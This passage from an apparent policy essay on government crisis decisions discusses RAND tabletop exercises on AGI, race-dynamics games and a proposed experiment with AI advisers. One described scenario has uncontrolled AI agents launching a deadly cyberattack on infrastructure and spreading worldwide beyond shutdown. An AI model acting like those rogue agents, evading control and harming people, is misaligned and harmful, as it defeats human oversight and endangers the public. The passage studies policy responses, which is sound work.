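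The optimist can treat the old 30% as a worst case only by also assuming that the number of crises won't grow. Even if AI only ever helped, ten times as many crises could raise the 18 points that come from fear and haste by more than AI saves on reading.

Past performance would be a more reliable lower bound on how well a government will do if the government kept the ability to work without AI, because it could return to its old methods whenever AI made its decisions worse. It would have to notice the decline, still employ people who knew those methods, and have time to switch. Noticing may be the hardest part, because an office that makes careless decisions can look efficient.

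Limits on a single step are more reliable than limits on a whole government. If a president works ten hours a day and must personally make twenty decisions in that time, he can spend at most half an hour on each, on average, whatever his staff can do. History helps us judge how well someone is likely to decide in half an hour, since it records what people overlooked when they had to hurry.

### What exercises add

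Exercises can put officials in situations that haven't happened yet. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of them on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. The runs had 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials, some very senior, and 33 were analysts.

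Each run lasted two hours. Participants played the members of a National Security Council committee, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. In the first half, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

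The participants' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Because they couldn't do both, they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In every run they wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses.

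These findings are useful because they identify decisions that faster staff work wouldn't settle. A president with excellent briefings would still have to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it before knowing who was responsible for the attack. AI might shorten that period of uncertainty by tracing the attack sooner. Participants wanted this capability, and many noted that the people who could build it mostly work for private companies. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws partly on five RAND exercises and similarly concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time.

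A later exercise comes closer to a multi-crisis period. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus had escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The main findings describe what participants wanted to have ready and don't include how much the arms race distracted them from the pandemic.

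*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects lessons from the facilitators of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which at least four players or teams act as governments or technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Recurring themes include the destabilising effect of the race, fragile international agreements, and unexpected crises that change the course of AI development. These are the facilitators' impressions of games they ran themselves, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

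None of these exercises shows how people with advanced AI advisers would cope. The Intelligence Rising games took place in 2024 or earlier, before such advisers existed. The description of RAND's cyberattack exercise mentions briefings by human experts but no AI assistants for the players. Participants also had to assume that technology had changed little beyond what the scenario specified. That amounts to the fixed-responder assumption, which made sense for a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. In Payne's nuclear simulations, AI models played the leaders and no people took part.

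Exercises also can't reproduce real fear, because participants know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. Groups that do well in an exercise might therefore do worse in a real emergency, and the number of groups that choose a response isn't an estimate of how often governments would choose it. The designers decide what goes wrong, so an exercise can't show which crises are likely.

A better experiment would give the same scenario to groups with and without AI advisers, and add a second crisis for half the groups of each kind. It would need many groups. Suppose a serious mistake occurred in one of five groups with AI advisers and four of five without. If the advisers made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 21% of the time. With twenty groups on each side and the same proportions, it would very rarely appear by chance. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics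 of AGI* has already run hundreds of simulations, so an experiment of that size is feasible.
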